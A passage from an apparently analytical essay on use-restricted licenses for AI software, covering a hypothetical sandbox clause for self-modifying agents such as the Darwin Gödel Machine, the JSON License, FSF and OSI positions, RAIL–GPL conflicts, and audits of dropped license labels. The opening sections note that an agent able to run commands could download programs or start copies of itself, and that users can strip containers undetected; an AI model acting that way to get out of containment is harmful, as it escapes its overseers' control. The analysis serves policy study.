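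Removing the word "prompts" would help the company but leave a large gap in the clause. The DGM's starting agent can run any command on its machine, so a new prompt could cause it to download a program or start another copy of itself without any change to its tools. In many scaffolds, editing a prompt also means editing the source code, because the prompts are written there.

A better exception would depend on what the agent can do. The clause could exempt prompt changes when the agent has a fixed set of tools and cannot run arbitrary commands. This would cover a customer-service bot that can only look up orders. The company's bug-fixing agent has to run code to test its repairs, so it would not qualify, and the company would still face more paperwork than the risk seems to justify.

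### An anonymous user running it without a sandbox

The clause is meant for a user who downloads the code, removes the container, gives the agent open internet access and leaves it running over the weekend. That user has broken condition (a), and also condition (b) if they removed the limits.

The licensor would not find out about the breach, because the agent runs on the user's own machine and nothing in the code reports back to its developers. McDuff and colleagues suggest watermarks and model fingerprints to trace licensed AI, but these identify a model or its output and can't be used to tell whether somebody removed a container. The breach would leave no public evidence unless the agent caused damage that was traced to its owner.

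The default settings probably protect users more than the clause could. A user who follows the DGM's setup instructions gets containers automatically and needs some skill to remove them. This protects against ignorance and laziness, which may well account for most unsafe runs, but not against someone determined to run the agent without containers.

A model provider has more power over an anonymous user than the scaffold's author does. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a document in which Anthropic explains that it limits Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but the company did not want to rely on users obeying them. The document's examples concern training models and designing chips, so a small experiment with a scaffold might not trigger the limits.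 A user running a downloaded model would avoid them altogether.

### How much of the original code survives

The clause applies to "every version derived from" the software. After many rewrites, it may be hard to tell whether a version still counts as derived, at least under copyright law.

If the original scaffold has 1,000 lines and each rewrite replaces a random tenth of the current lines without changing the total, the share of original lines after *n* rewrites is 0.9 to the power *n*. Another agent might instead keep the old lines and add 100 new ones each time.

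| Rewrites | Original lines left when replacing 10% | Share of the code | Original lines left when adding 100 | Share of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 90% | 1,000 | 91% |
| 10 | 349 | 35% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 20 | 122 | 12% | 1,000 | 33% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 17% |

The share of original code falls in both cases, but after fifty rewrites the agent that adds code still contains everything its author wrote, so the author's claim is about as strong as it was at the start. The agent that replaces code has five original lines left, and they might be blank lines or import statements.

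Counting lines is only a rough guide, because a rewritten line may still closely follow the one it replaced, just as a translated novel follows the original while sharing few of its words. Courts would have to decide whether a particular self-modification infringes.

The DGM probably behaves more like the agent that adds code. Zhang and colleagues describe changes such as more precise viewing and editing of files, several attempts at each task, and a step that picks the best attempt. These mostly extend the original tools or add to the workflow. The 80 iterations also formed a branching tree, so the best agent was the product of far fewer than 80 successive rewrites.

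Anyone who runs the whole DGM also copies the archive and parent-selection code, which no agent can change. The original author keeps a claim over that code however much the agents evolve. The author's claim is weakest when someone takes a heavily rewritten agent out of the archive and uses it alone.

A licensor could define a derived version by its history, so that the clause covers anything the software produced, directly or through earlier versions, whether or not any original code remains. The DGM's archive would show which version produced which. This definition might work as a contract term between licensor and licensee. But it cannot extend the copyright, so someone who received a version with no original code in it, and never agreed to the license, would face little risk in ignoring the clause.

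### Someone who has an AI rewrite the scaffold

The last user gives an AI the published paper and asks it to build the same system without copying the DGM's code. The clause does not bind this user, because copyright protects the code as written, not the method of sampling a parent from an archive, asking it to edit itself, and testing the child. The paper explains this method in detail and includes pseudocode.

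A public brief on FablePool's *Project pool* already calls for an AI to build `open-dgm`, a Darwin Gödel Machine framework under the MIT or Apache 2.0 license. It also calls for each descendant to run in a sandbox, a safety practice that no license required the writer to include. But neither MIT nor Apache 2.0 would oblige the next user to keep the sandbox.

Rewriting software used to be expensive enough to discourage most people. In the traditional "clean room" method, one team studies a program and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the code builds a new program from it. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Open source maintainers need an answer to AI clean rooms* describes how AI has changed this. After the code for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code leaked, the maintainer of a popular copy feared a lawsuit and had OpenAI's Codex rewrite it in another programming language.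 Codex converted about 512,000 lines overnight. Claude Code is itself an agent scaffold, far larger than the DGM's deliberately simple starting agent.

That overnight rewrite is a weaker legal precedent than it sounds. The maintainer called it a clean room, but according to the blog, Codex was working from the leaked code, and translating a program into another language can still count as adapting it. The same doubt applies to a TypeScript version of HyperAgents, whose developers describe it in HyperAgents' *Introduction* as both inspired by the Meta project and "ported" from it. The Creative Commons terms might apply to them if they converted the Python files, but not if they worked only from the paper.

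The maintainers of chardet, a Python tool that detects text encoding, had Claude Code rewrite the whole project and released the result as version 7.0.0 under MIT instead of the copyleft LGPL. The original author objected that this might violate the old license. 12 Grams of Carbon stresses that the legal theory behind such rewrites is untested, and the uncertain copyright status of AI-written code makes it harder to predict how a court would rule.

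The blog proposes the "Ship of Theseus" license, a short addition to a project's main license. It defines equivalent software made with AI from a project's code, documentation or behavior as a derivative work, even if the two share no code. This might make a cautious company hesitate, which is one of the blog's aims. But a person who works only from a published paper doesn't need the copyright owner's permission, so they have no reason to accept the owner's definition of a derivative work. To keep the method from that person, Zhang and colleagues would have had to withhold the paper as well as the code.

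## The JSON License: why use restrictions conflict with the Open Source Definition

Programmers were rewriting use-restricted code long before AI made it easy. One early example was a small library for JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. Its author, Douglas Crockford, published the library under the MIT License with one extra sentence, which appears in SPDX's *JSON License*: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." The license covers Crockford's programs but not the JSON format, which anyone can use.

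### Why Crockford added the sentence

In a talk transcribed by the GitHub user eduncan911, Crockford said he was choosing a license in late 2002, early in the US war on terror, when the president was promising to go after "the evildoers". He felt he should do his part, so he added the line. He refused many requests to change the license. In *Seven Notable Legal Developments In Open Source In 2016*, Fontana (2017), then a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, could not tell whether Crockford meant the line as a joke, a political statement or both.

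Crockford said that about once a year someone wrote to say they would not use his software because of the clause, and he joked that this proved the license was working. Some demanded the right to use it for evil. Others worried that a use they thought harmless might look evil to someone else.

A lawyer from IBM also wrote to Crockford about once a year. IBM was fairly sure it wouldn't use the code for evil, but it couldn't promise the same for its customers. Crockford gave IBM and its "customers, partners, and minions" permission to use JSLint, his tool for finding JavaScript errors, for evil. The lawyer thanked him. The lawyer's concern was a normal one, because a company that passes software on can't watch what every customer does with it. A flow-down clause creates the same problem in every later contract.

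### The institutions that refused the code

Fedora and Debian, which distribute versions of the Linux operating system, treated the license as unacceptable. In August 2012, a developer who had noticed the sentence about evil in the license text asked Fedora's legal mailing list about a package whose license was catalogued as "Freeware" (Fedora, 2012). The reply was that the license was neither free nor open source and that Fedora could not use the package. When another developer asked about the license in May 2019, Izdebski (2019) replied that the license was still on Fedora's list of "bad licenses".

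As a substitute for the original library, Debian's *libandroid-json-org-java* (2012) packages a version that Android's developers had rewritten and released under Apache 2.0. The package's records describe the original as "evil licensed". According to a November 2014 message in the Debian bug report *libjson-java contains non free elements from json.org*, Crockford had also released a version under Apache 2.0 in 2006 so that an Apache project could include it. His download link had since stopped working, but Fedora hosted a copy.

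In March 2012, Fox (2012) warned that many developers had JSON-licensed code among their dependencies (the libraries their software relies on) without knowing it. He pointed out that nobody needs to pay a lawyer to evaluate the standard MIT License, but that the JSON License's modified version required one. Fox was writing for Sonatype, which sells tools for finding such licenses, but IBM's letters suggest he was right about the need for a lawyer.

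The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many widely used open-source projects, took longer to object. For years it had listed the license in Category A, which contains licenses its projects could freely use. In October 2016, according to Fontana, Ted Dunning asked the foundation to reconsider because the license was "substantially hindering downstream adoption". The foundation's head of legal affairs, Jim Jagielski, then moved the license to Category X, the list of forbidden licenses.

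*JSON License and Apache Projects* (Jagielski, 2016), an order dated November 23, barred any project from starting to use the code. Projects that had already released software with it had until April 30, 2017 to replace or remove it, and had to tell their users about it in the meantime. Jagielski's reason was simply that the Open Source Initiative had not approved the license. He acknowledged no real "outcry" from users. That doesn't contradict Dunning, because a company that dislikes a license can choose other software without complaining.

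Fedora, Debian and Apache refused the code because its license didn't meet their standards for free or open-source software, and IBM asked for special permission because it couldn't vouch for its customers. The clause against evil use visibly hindered organizations that read licenses carefully and showed no sign of planning harm. No known case shows it stopping someone who did plan harm. The lack of a case is weak evidence, since a person who quietly gave up a harmful project would leave no record, but it carries some weight because the software was popular and the clause had been public for fourteen years when Apache acted. A clause on agent experiments could easily work the same way, hindering a university whose lawyers study it but not an anonymous user who never opens the license file.

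### The Open Source Definition and freedom zero

Fedora and Apache were applying rules that long predate AI licenses. In the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), criterion 5 forbids discrimination against any person or group, and criterion 6 forbids restricting anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. According to the annotations, criterion 5 keeps the pool of possible contributors as diverse as possible, and criterion 6 is mainly meant to stop licenses from excluding commercial users.

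The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GPL, starts from the user's rights instead. It lists four essential freedoms. GNU's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* describes the first, freedom zero, as the freedom to run the program "as you wish, for whatever purpose".

The difference in wording could matter for the illustrative clause on self-modification loops. The clause clearly violates freedom zero, because running the program "as you wish" includes running it without a sandbox. But it doesn't exclude any field, since users can still do self-improvement research in a sandbox, so a licensor might argue that it regulates only how the program is used and satisfies criterion 6. That argument is not very convincing, because the clause burdens only one kind of research.

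### Vague words and clashing lists

The JSON License doesn't define "Good" or "Evil", so it is unclear which uses it allows. Some people argued that this vagueness made the restriction unenforceable and therefore safe to ignore. According to Fontana, the FSF replied that users can't presume a restriction is unenforceable, and IBM's lawyers presumably thought the same.

RAILs are much more specific, but lawyers still find them unclear. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, thought it significant that leading developers were adopting use rules at all, but the wording left him unsure whether the drafters meant to act against unethical uses or mostly wanted to express concern. A clause about sandboxes would be clearer, because whether a program could reach the internet is a factual question. Even so, the example of nightly prompt changes showed that precise wording can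 cover more than its author intended.

Even precisely worded use restrictions can become hard to follow when many programs have different ones. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, FSF founder Stallman imagines an operating system in which one program bans meat processing, another bans only processing pigs, and a third allows processing any vegetable except spinach. Before starting a task, the user would have to check the license of every program involved and of the hundreds of components those programs rely on. Stallman expects most people would give up and use proprietary software.

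The RAIL generator shows how quickly this could happen. Its fifteen optional clauses allow 2¹⁵, or 32,768, different selections. Suppose a project combines ten components, and each component's author picked three optional clauses at random. The chance that none of the ten picked a particular clause is (12/15)¹⁰, or about 11%, so the project would be bound by about 13 of the 15 on average. Real authors don't pick at random, and their choices would probably overlap more. The generator also gives every author the same wording, so users don't have to compare ten different definitions of surveillance, but the combined list can still grow with each added component.

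### Authors as judges of their users

Stallman's other main objection is that developers shouldn't have this power over users even if the restrictions worked. He compares a use-restricted program to a pen sold with conditions on what its owner may write. People disagree about ethics. Stallman, for example, supports medical experiments on animals, which an animal-rights group had proposed forbidding through a license, and he would oppose a ban on military use because he isn't a pacifist.

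This objection is weaker against a sandbox requirement than against a ban on military use, because few people would defend running self-modifying code on an open network as a matter of conscience. But people might well disagree about which precautions are enough, and the license would let the original author decide for everyone who used the code.

Stallman also doubts that restrictions would work. A state that tortures people will ignore a license against torture, and its courts will dismiss the developer's lawsuit. He thinks it is unclear whether copyright can support limits on private activities. His examples involve governments and powerful businesses, so they apply less to a hobbyist running an agent at home, who has no such protection but is much harder to find.

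He does leave developers one way to influence use, by deciding what features to write. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers did something similar when they made containers part of the standard setup. This default is compatible with every open-source license because users remain free to remove it.

### Named companies and human rights

Other developers have tried to make the forbidden uses clearer. In August 2018, a maintainer of Lerna, a tool for managing JavaScript projects, changed its MIT license to deny use to a list of organizations, including Microsoft and Palantir, because of their work with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The restriction was specific, but it directly violated criterion 5. Another maintainer restored the ordinary MIT License within days.

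The software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke took a different approach in 2019 with the Hippocratic License. Version 2.1, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Hippocratic License v2.1*, gives the user broad permission "if consistent with Human Rights Laws and Human Rights Principles". Governments and courts have spent decades interpreting that standard, so it depends less on the author's opinions than "Good, not Evil" does. A small company would still need a lawyer to say whether a particular contract complied.

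Ehmke is a leading figure in the Ethical Source movement, which limits freedom zero to protect people whom software might harm. *‘Ethical Source’*, in the researchers' handbook The Turing Way, notes that the movement's licenses otherwise resemble open-source ones and that relatively few projects have adopted them.

### The two bodies on AI licenses

The FSF declared in April 2026 that RAILs are nonfree and unethical. The FSF's licensing manager, as quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, argues that these licenses don't require developers to release what users need to control their own computing, such as the training data, settings and source code. A developer can therefore comply with a RAIL and still have power over users. The FSF recommends strong copyleft instead, with the copyrights held by organizations that have the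 resources to enforce them.

Part of this criticism applies equally to licenses the FSF accepts. The RAIL Initiative's comparison table shows that neither the MIT License nor OpenRAIL-S requires users to disclose source code, yet the FSF considers MIT a free license. The real difference between the two is that OpenRAIL-S restricts how the software may be used.

The GPL forbids companies from distributing modified programs without the source, and several Slashdot readers objected that the FSF therefore restricts behavior too. But the GPL's restrictions apply when someone copies, changes or distributes a program, and its text states that the act of running the program "is not restricted". A company can use GPL software privately for any purpose, whereas the clauses in a RAIL are mostly about that private use.

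The Open Source Initiative settled its position on use limits in the Open Source AI Definition 1.0, published in October 2024. An AI system must come with the freedom to use it for any purpose and without asking permission. The definition also requires the code to be under a license approved by the Open Source Initiative, which excludes a RAIL. Before then, the organization had held a webinar, *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, that included Daniel McDuff and Danish Contractor, two of the researchers who had argued for behavioral-use clauses. Some people in that debate wanted to keep the existing meaning of "open source" and call restricted models "responsible source".

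In April 2023, a software engineer asked the Open Source Initiative to approve a Restricted Artificial Intelligence License, which shares the RAIL acronym but is unrelated to the RAIL Initiative. It would have added limits for "AI entities" to existing open-source licenses. Carlo Piana, a member of the organization's board, replied in a personal capacity as a licensing expert. In *Approval*, Piana (2023) wrote that the license directly violated criteria 5 and 6 and that the organization should reject it outright. He thought legislation was more likely than open-source licensing to influence how people handle AI.

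### The case for a separate category

The RAIL Initiative accepts that its licenses are not open source but considers OpenRAILs "open" because people can reuse, adapt and sell the work. Its stated aim is to combine openness with responsibility, and it has little interest in arguing over who controls the word "open". It also tells developers to use an open-source license if that suits their goals better.

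Defenders of use restrictions think AI is different enough to need its own kind of license. In an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis relies, like Contractor and colleagues, on the licensor's knowledge of a model's limitations. The pen in Stallman's comparison has no documented failure modes of this kind. Alek Tarkowski, strategy director at the think tank Open Future Foundation, goes further in *On the emerging landscape of open AI*. For him, the key question is whether the definitions of open should change to include responsible licensing as one form of openness, rather than whether a RAIL meets the current definition. He also mentions doubts about whether use restrictions work, but doesn't settle them.

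A new category addresses the complaint about labels but not the practical problems. Apache's lawyers would still have banned the JSON License if Crockford had called it "responsible source", because their test was whether the Open Source Initiative had approved it. The RAIL Initiative itself warns that moving a popular project from a permissive license to an OpenRAIL may deter some users or lead them to fork an earlier version.

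The argument that AI is special also fits models better than scaffolds. A model's parameters are a new kind of object, and its developer may know about failures that users can't see. A scaffold is ordinary source code, often a few thousand lines of Python, and developers routinely combine it with other people's code, most of which is under open-source licenses.

### Combining a RAIL with the GPL

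ccBT, the software project with a generated RAIL, shows what can go wrong. ccBitTorrent's *License* describes a "dual-license arrangement" of GPL-2.0 and its RAIL-AMS. Dual licensing usually lets the user choose between two licenses, but ccBT requires users to comply with both at once.

Nobody can share a modified version of the program while complying with both the GPL and the RAIL. The GPL lets users change the program and pass it on, and the RAIL forbids both. Under section 6 of the GPL, anyone who redistributes the program "may not impose any further restrictions" on recipients. Under section 7, users who can't satisfy both the GPL and their other obligations may not distribute the program at all.

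ccBT could remove the most obvious contradiction by switching to an OpenRAIL, which allows distribution and derivatives. The conflict would remain, because a ban on military use is itself a further restriction. Trisquel's *Licenses and compatibility* states the general rule that a nonfree license is automatically incompatible with the GPL, and its list of nonfree licenses includes both the JSON License and an early version of the Hippocratic License.

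Section 6 binds people who received code under the GPL. Developers who wrote every line themselves can offer it on any terms, even contradictory ones that confuse their users. If they included someone else's GPL code, they are licensees too, and adding a RAIL would violate that person's license.

Newer versions of the GPL go further by letting users delete added restrictions, a right the FSF says it has given them since 2007 in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *The FSF Condemns Unauthorized Derivatives of GNU Licenses*. The AGPL, a variant for software that runs on servers, includes the same right, and the Software Freedom Conservancy's *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026) encourages users to look out for such additions. If a developer attached use restrictions to an agent under GPL-3.0, someone might therefore lawfully remove them, although litigation has tested whether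 users can do this when the original author added the restrictions.

A developer with an agent under OpenRAIL-S would face these choices when adding other people's code:

| License of the added code | Can the developer publish the combined agent with its use restrictions? |
|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | Yes, if the required notices stay in place |
| GPL-2.0 | No, because the use restrictions are further restrictions |
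| GPL-3.0 | No, and recipients may delete the added restrictions |
| Another OpenRAIL | Yes, if the new terms include both lists of restrictions |

A self-improving agent could create this conflict without anyone noticing. For example, it might copy a useful function from a GPL-2.0 project into its own scaffold. The experimenter can keep running the new version, since the GPL doesn't restrict running a program or changing a private copy, but publishing the agent would be a problem. The agent's descendants may also contain the function, so the experimenter would have to find and replace it in each of them or keep those versions private.

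### A duty to label AI output

In early 2025, the Open Source Initiative's license reviewers discussed a milder term in the proposed ModelGo license, which lets users distribute a model's output only if they indicate that it may contain AI-generated content. The AI Scientist's disclosure requirement is similar but covers only scientific manuscripts.

In the discussion *Notice requirement for model output* (Riehle, 2025), ModelGo's author argued that the notice requirement didn't restrict what anyone could use the output for. He said it was meant to reduce misinformation and didn't require a watermark. Josh Berkus, another participant, found the requirement novel. It reminded him of older license terms that made users advertise the names of a program's contributors, except that this notice would warn readers rather than credit anyone. He expected such terms to become popular and wanted the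 group to work out whether they were a problem under the Open Source Definition. Dirk Riehle added that researchers already have to declare their use of AI when they submit articles, though not necessarily which system they used.

These were individual opinions, not a ruling, but nobody in the exchange dismissed the term as Piana had dismissed the Restricted AI License. A labeling duty leaves every field of use open and applies only when someone distributes the output. A developer of self-improving agents could draft a similar safety term, requiring anyone who distributes an evolved agent to include the record of its changes and say whether a person had reviewed them. Such a term might have some chance of approval as an open-source term and would help the next user judge the agent before running it, but it would not apply to experiments whose results nobody publishes.

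## StarCoder: what happens to use restrictions as software is reused

Use restrictions can influence the next developer only if they are still attached to the work when that developer reuses it. Researchers have checked whether restrictions stay attached for large numbers of AI models, and one of their clearest examples is StarCoder, a model that writes program code. BigCode, an open research collaboration, released it in 2023 under an OpenRAIL license. According to *StarCoder* (2023), the model has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on GitHub repositories with permissive licenses, so the use restrictions start with the model, not its training data.

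Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Trust the Label* that 314 of the 321 StarCoder applications with a known license had dropped the model's license label. Whether their developers did anything wrong depends on what the model's license requires of them.

### What the license asks of people who build on StarCoder

StarCoder's license, reproduced in AboutCode's *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*, allows people to copy and modify the model only if they comply with fourteen use restrictions. The flow-down clause applies when someone "Shares" the model or a modified version of it, which includes offering it as a hosted service. As with other OpenRAILs, that person may choose their own license if it keeps the restrictions, but StarCoder's license also lets them substitute similar restrictions that serve the same purpose. They must also give recipients a copy of the agreement,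 keep the copyright notices, and pass on the model's documentation, with an equally good description of any changes.

BigCode counts a coding assistant built on a fine-tuned StarCoder (one trained further on new data) as a modification of the model, so a company that sells such an assistant has to include the model's use restrictions in its terms of service.

BigCode let companies reword the restrictions because the previous version had caused problems. According to OECD's *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023), corporate lawyers might struggle to match the old wording to restrictions already in their contracts, so BigCode tested clauses against some commercial contracts. The old version also required distributors to make the restrictions enforceable, but Mitchell pointed out that it was unclear whether the original developers, people harmed by misuse, or only the distributor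 could enforce them. BigCode's clause avoids the word "enforceable" but doesn't settle who could sue if a company several steps down the distribution chain omitted the restrictions.

StarCoder's license is an M license, so it does not cover source code, which BigCode publishes under Apache 2.0. BigCode also claims no rights in the model's output, so an agent could use StarCoder to rewrite its own scaffold, and the new scaffold would not count as a modification of the model. The license does, however, count training a second model on StarCoder's output as a modification. If the operator published the rewritten scaffold, one of the license's fourteen restrictions would require a statement that a machine had written the code. None of the fourteen concerns self-modification or sandboxes.

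### Tracing licenses from models to applications

An earlier audit by the same five researchers, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), collected license labels for 1,627,519 models and 364,917 datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. The researchers selected the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python files containing those models' names. They then analyzed the structure of each file to exclude any that merely mentioned a model in a comment. This left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models. They ran a license scanner on the license and notice files in each repository. The results about applications are therefore based only on these popular models.

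The researchers classed 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and a repository, or 35.5%, as license conflicts. In about 97% of these conflicts, permissive terms replaced restrictive ones. Most involved a permissively licensed repository that used a model under a machine-learning license, a category that includes OpenRAIL and Meta's Llama license. Only 0.4% of repositories kept a machine-learning license when the model had one.

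The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the compatibility rules from the European Commission's licensing tool, the rate fell to 3.2%. They argue that the Commission's rules, written for conventional software, miss the special terms of AI licenses. That criticism is reasonable, but their own rules treat a permissively licensed program that uses an OpenRAIL model as a conflict, which is debatable.

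The July 2026 audit that included StarCoder followed longer chains, from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses it. The audit covered 232,270 chains, with 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one part had no declared license, so Jewitt and colleagues measured how well each kind of license survived in the remaining 87,639. Machine-learning licenses survived 55.8% of the steps from dataset to model but only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. The sample is also limited to models that declare their training data, which only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face do.

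### Why the survival figures differ

The gap between 55.8% and 4.2% is probably due largely to where people publish. In the 2025 audit, machine-learning licenses made up 19.0% of the license labels on Hugging Face models but only 0.2% of those in GitHub repositories.

These shares roughly indicate how often a license would survive by chance. If publishers ignored the upstream license and picked one at random from those in common use, a model would match its dataset's machine-learning license about one time in five, and an application would match its model's about one time in 500. The 55.8% survival rate is far above chance, so many model publishers seem to follow the dataset's license, or perhaps published the dataset themselves. The 0.4% rate for applications in the 2025 audit is only about twice the chance rate.

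Copyleft licenses show the opposite pattern in the July 2026 audit, with 0.9% surviving from dataset to model and 39.0% from model to application. Jewitt and colleagues note that copyleft comes from software, where tools have supported it for decades, whereas ordinary license-checking tools have no precedent for behavioral-use clauses.

Many applications are also linked to a model only by a line of code with the model's name. The license label on such a repository describes the developer's own program, so the developer has less reason to copy the model's license than someone who publishes a modified model.

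The two audits also differ on how often the machine-learning label was kept in the step from model to application, 0.4% versus 4.2%. Differences in sampling and counting probably explain much of this gap. Publishers who declare their training data may attract more careful users. The later audit also counts chains, so an application whose model lists ten datasets can count ten times, and a few applications that kept the label could raise the rate considerably. In both audits, though, more than 95% of these steps lost the label.

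### Models built from other models

Flow-down clauses apply more clearly when someone publishes a modified model. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, June 2026) examined the licenses of 908,449 Hugging Face models with a declared parent or descendant. Its software traced each model's license through descendants made by fine-tuning, merging, compression, or adding adapters, which are small files that change a model's behavior. It flagged 119,898 models (13.2%) for failing to pass on an ancestor's restrictive terms.

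The 13.2% is a share of all the models in the study, including those whose ancestors had no restrictions. The failure rate among models with restricted ancestors must be higher, though the figure doesn't show by how much.

Fine-tuned models were the most likely to get a more permissive label. In 8.05% of fine-tuning links, the new model had a permissive license where its parent had a restrictive one. Han and colleagues suspect that developers who have spent money and used private data on fine-tuning see the result as entirely their own. Adapters more often lost their license. Of the parent models, 4.49% lacked a license, compared with 56.67% of the adapters made for them.

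Some of these mistakes are easy to make. One merged model listed three parents but had 19 ancestors, and its publisher would have had to trace all of them to work out which terms applied. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, also found that licenses tend to change from restrictive to permissive or copyleft between a model and those derived from it.

Uploading a fine-tuned version of StarCoder under a plain Apache license would be good evidence of a breach, because the flow-down clause covers exactly that act. The license label alone wouldn't be conclusive, though, since the uploader might have included the restrictions in a separate file. Han and colleagues likewise describe their results as indications of risk, not legal findings.

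Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, tested 60 apparent conflicts by reporting them to developers. Developers had confirmed 11 and fixed 8 by the time of writing, and 6 of the confirmed cases involved AI-specific licenses. The other 49 may include false alarms, but many developers may not have answered. Half of the license questions that Wang and colleagues found on Hugging Face model pages were still unresolved after two years.

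### Missing license texts

Developers also lose the terms of licenses that require almost nothing of them. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (February 2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues checked whether datasets, models and applications labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD included the license text. These licenses require people to keep that text and the copyright notice. The full text was missing from 96.5% of 1,015 datasets and 95.8% of 4,077 models, but 91.9% of 16,408 GitHub applications included it.

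Most of those applications, though, included their own license but not the model's notice. The researchers followed 2,104 links to applications from the few models with complete paperwork. Only 121 of the applications, or 5.75%, had kept the model's copyright notice.

The audit did not cover RAILs, but it is a useful comparison. If application developers were removing use restrictions because they disliked them, they should have kept harmless copyright notices much more often. They didn't, so carelessness and habit are probably the main reasons. The July 2026 audit found that permissive labels survived 95.1% of whole chains, but most GitHub projects have a permissive license anyway, so that figure is weak evidence that anyone preserved the original terms.

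Platform design may contribute. GitHub projects usually have a separate license file, while Hugging Face publishers mostly state the license on the model's description page. A developer can choose "OpenRAIL" there without including the list of forbidden uses, so the next user sees only the license's name and has to look up the restrictions.

### A dropped label and a forbidden use

Someone who installs an MIT-licensed program that uses StarCoder would usually have to accept the model's license separately, so they would see its use restrictions even if the program isn't labeled with them. BigCode shows developers how to load its models with code that contains the model's name. When another person runs that code, their computer normally downloads the model from Hugging Face, where they must first log in and accept the license. BigCode's *StarCoder* shows the acceptance form, which has a checkbox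 for agreeing to the "use restrictions and sharing requirements".

The developer of such a program may not have breached the flow-down clause either, because they never passed on the model. Other ways of building on StarCoder create clearer duties:

| What the developer offers | What they must pass on | What an audit of labels can detect |
|---|---|---|
| A program that downloads StarCoder by name | Arguably nothing, since the user gets the model from BigCode's page | A different license on the program, which may be lawful |
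| A fine-tuned StarCoder for others to download | The restrictions, the agreement, the notices and the documentation | A different license on the model, which suggests a breach |
| A hosted coding assistant built on StarCoder | The same, with the restrictions in the terms of service | Little, because the terms of service are not in the repository |

In a preliminary count, Jewitt and colleagues found that 81.5% of repositories that call commercial models over the internet had permissive licenses. An MIT license on one of these programs covers the developer's code but doesn't replace the provider's terms. The same can be true of a program that uses an OpenRAIL model. The 2025 audit acknowledges that an application's own code may be under a different license from the model, as long as the application includes the model's terms.

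The July 2026 audit tracked license labels, so its data do not establish its conclusion that no record of the prohibitions survives in the 314 StarCoder applications. A README can state terms that the label omits, as in Gitee's copy of the AI Scientist. It is safer to conclude that someone who relied on the label would not learn about the prohibitions.

None of the audits examined what people did with the software. Someone could drop every license notice and still use StarCoder only for a permitted purpose, such as teaching programming, or keep a complete copy of the license in a repository of malware. The 314 applications therefore cannot be counted as cases of misuse, and the audits provide no estimate of how common misuse is.

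Use restrictions are still harder to justify when notice of them gets lost. Contractor and colleagues expected corporate lawyers to check license terms and keep their companies from forbidden uses. A lawyer whose scanner shows only "MIT" has no reason to look further. Depending on how courts treat the license, users might be bound by terms they never saw, but those terms can't have influenced their choices.

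StarCoder's login page avoids part of this problem by showing the license to each person who downloads the model. This stops working once someone uploads a modified copy elsewhere without a similar page.

### What an audit of agent forks would have to measure

These audits follow datasets and models and treat program code only as the last step. They don't show what happens when one developer copies another's agent scaffold, changes it and publishes the result. Wang and colleagues removed forks from their sample before the analysis. This makes sense for counting separate projects, but it excludes the copies that matter most here.

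Few popular agents may have use restrictions that could be lost when their code is reused. *AgentStripes* (2026), which assesses the maturity of AI agents, sampled 30 popular agent repositories and found 20 under MIT and 10 under Apache 2.0. The sample is small, and the study wasn't designed as a survey of licenses. Restrictions are more common on models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that about 21% of the top 500 downloadable models had some form of use policy.

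An audit would therefore have to start with the few scaffolds that have a use-restricted license and find their copies. GitHub lists declared forks, but a new fork automatically includes the original license file, so counting unchanged forks would make it look as if the license almost always survives copying. The useful cases are copies that someone has changed and published.

Many of those copies won't be declared as forks. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo et al., 2026) compared 137,470 "skills", packages of instructions and code that add an ability to an agent. Of these, 66.8% belonged to at least one pair of near-copies or adaptations, and 95.3% of the pairs had different authors. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (Kim, Jiang et al., 2026) found a similar problem in repositories of agent tools. In manual checks of pairs that one similarity measure had rated highly,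 85% were real copies, compared with 60% for another measure. An audit of agent forks would have to compare the files themselves and have people check a sample of the matches.

Comparing code may not be enough if the agent rewrites itself. Zhu and colleagues describe a case in which a second author moved all 26 code blocks out of a skill's main file. Comparing the code in the two files therefore showed no similarity, although the original author's name was still in the file's description. Self-improving agents could cause the same problem without anyone intending it, though an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's would help.

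For each copy, the auditors would need to know which version it came from, because a copy of the AI Scientist from 2024 may lawfully remain under Apache 2.0. They would then look for the license text, the README notice and any notices inside the code files, and check whether the terms for a derived product include the restrictions. Researchers could also test the effect of self-modification directly by putting a license notice in every file of an agent, running it in a sandbox for 80 iterations, and counting how many notices remained in each generation.

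Measuring unsafe use would be harder. A repository can show that someone deleted the container setup or raised a time limit, but not whether they later ran the agent on an open network. To find that out, the auditors would need surveys, incident reports or voluntary logs. They would also need a comparison group of similar agents under permissive licenses. If people remove the sandbox equally often in both groups, the restriction probably has little effect, even if every copy still contains the full license.

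## Llama and Stable Diffusion: breaches by users the licensor could not reach

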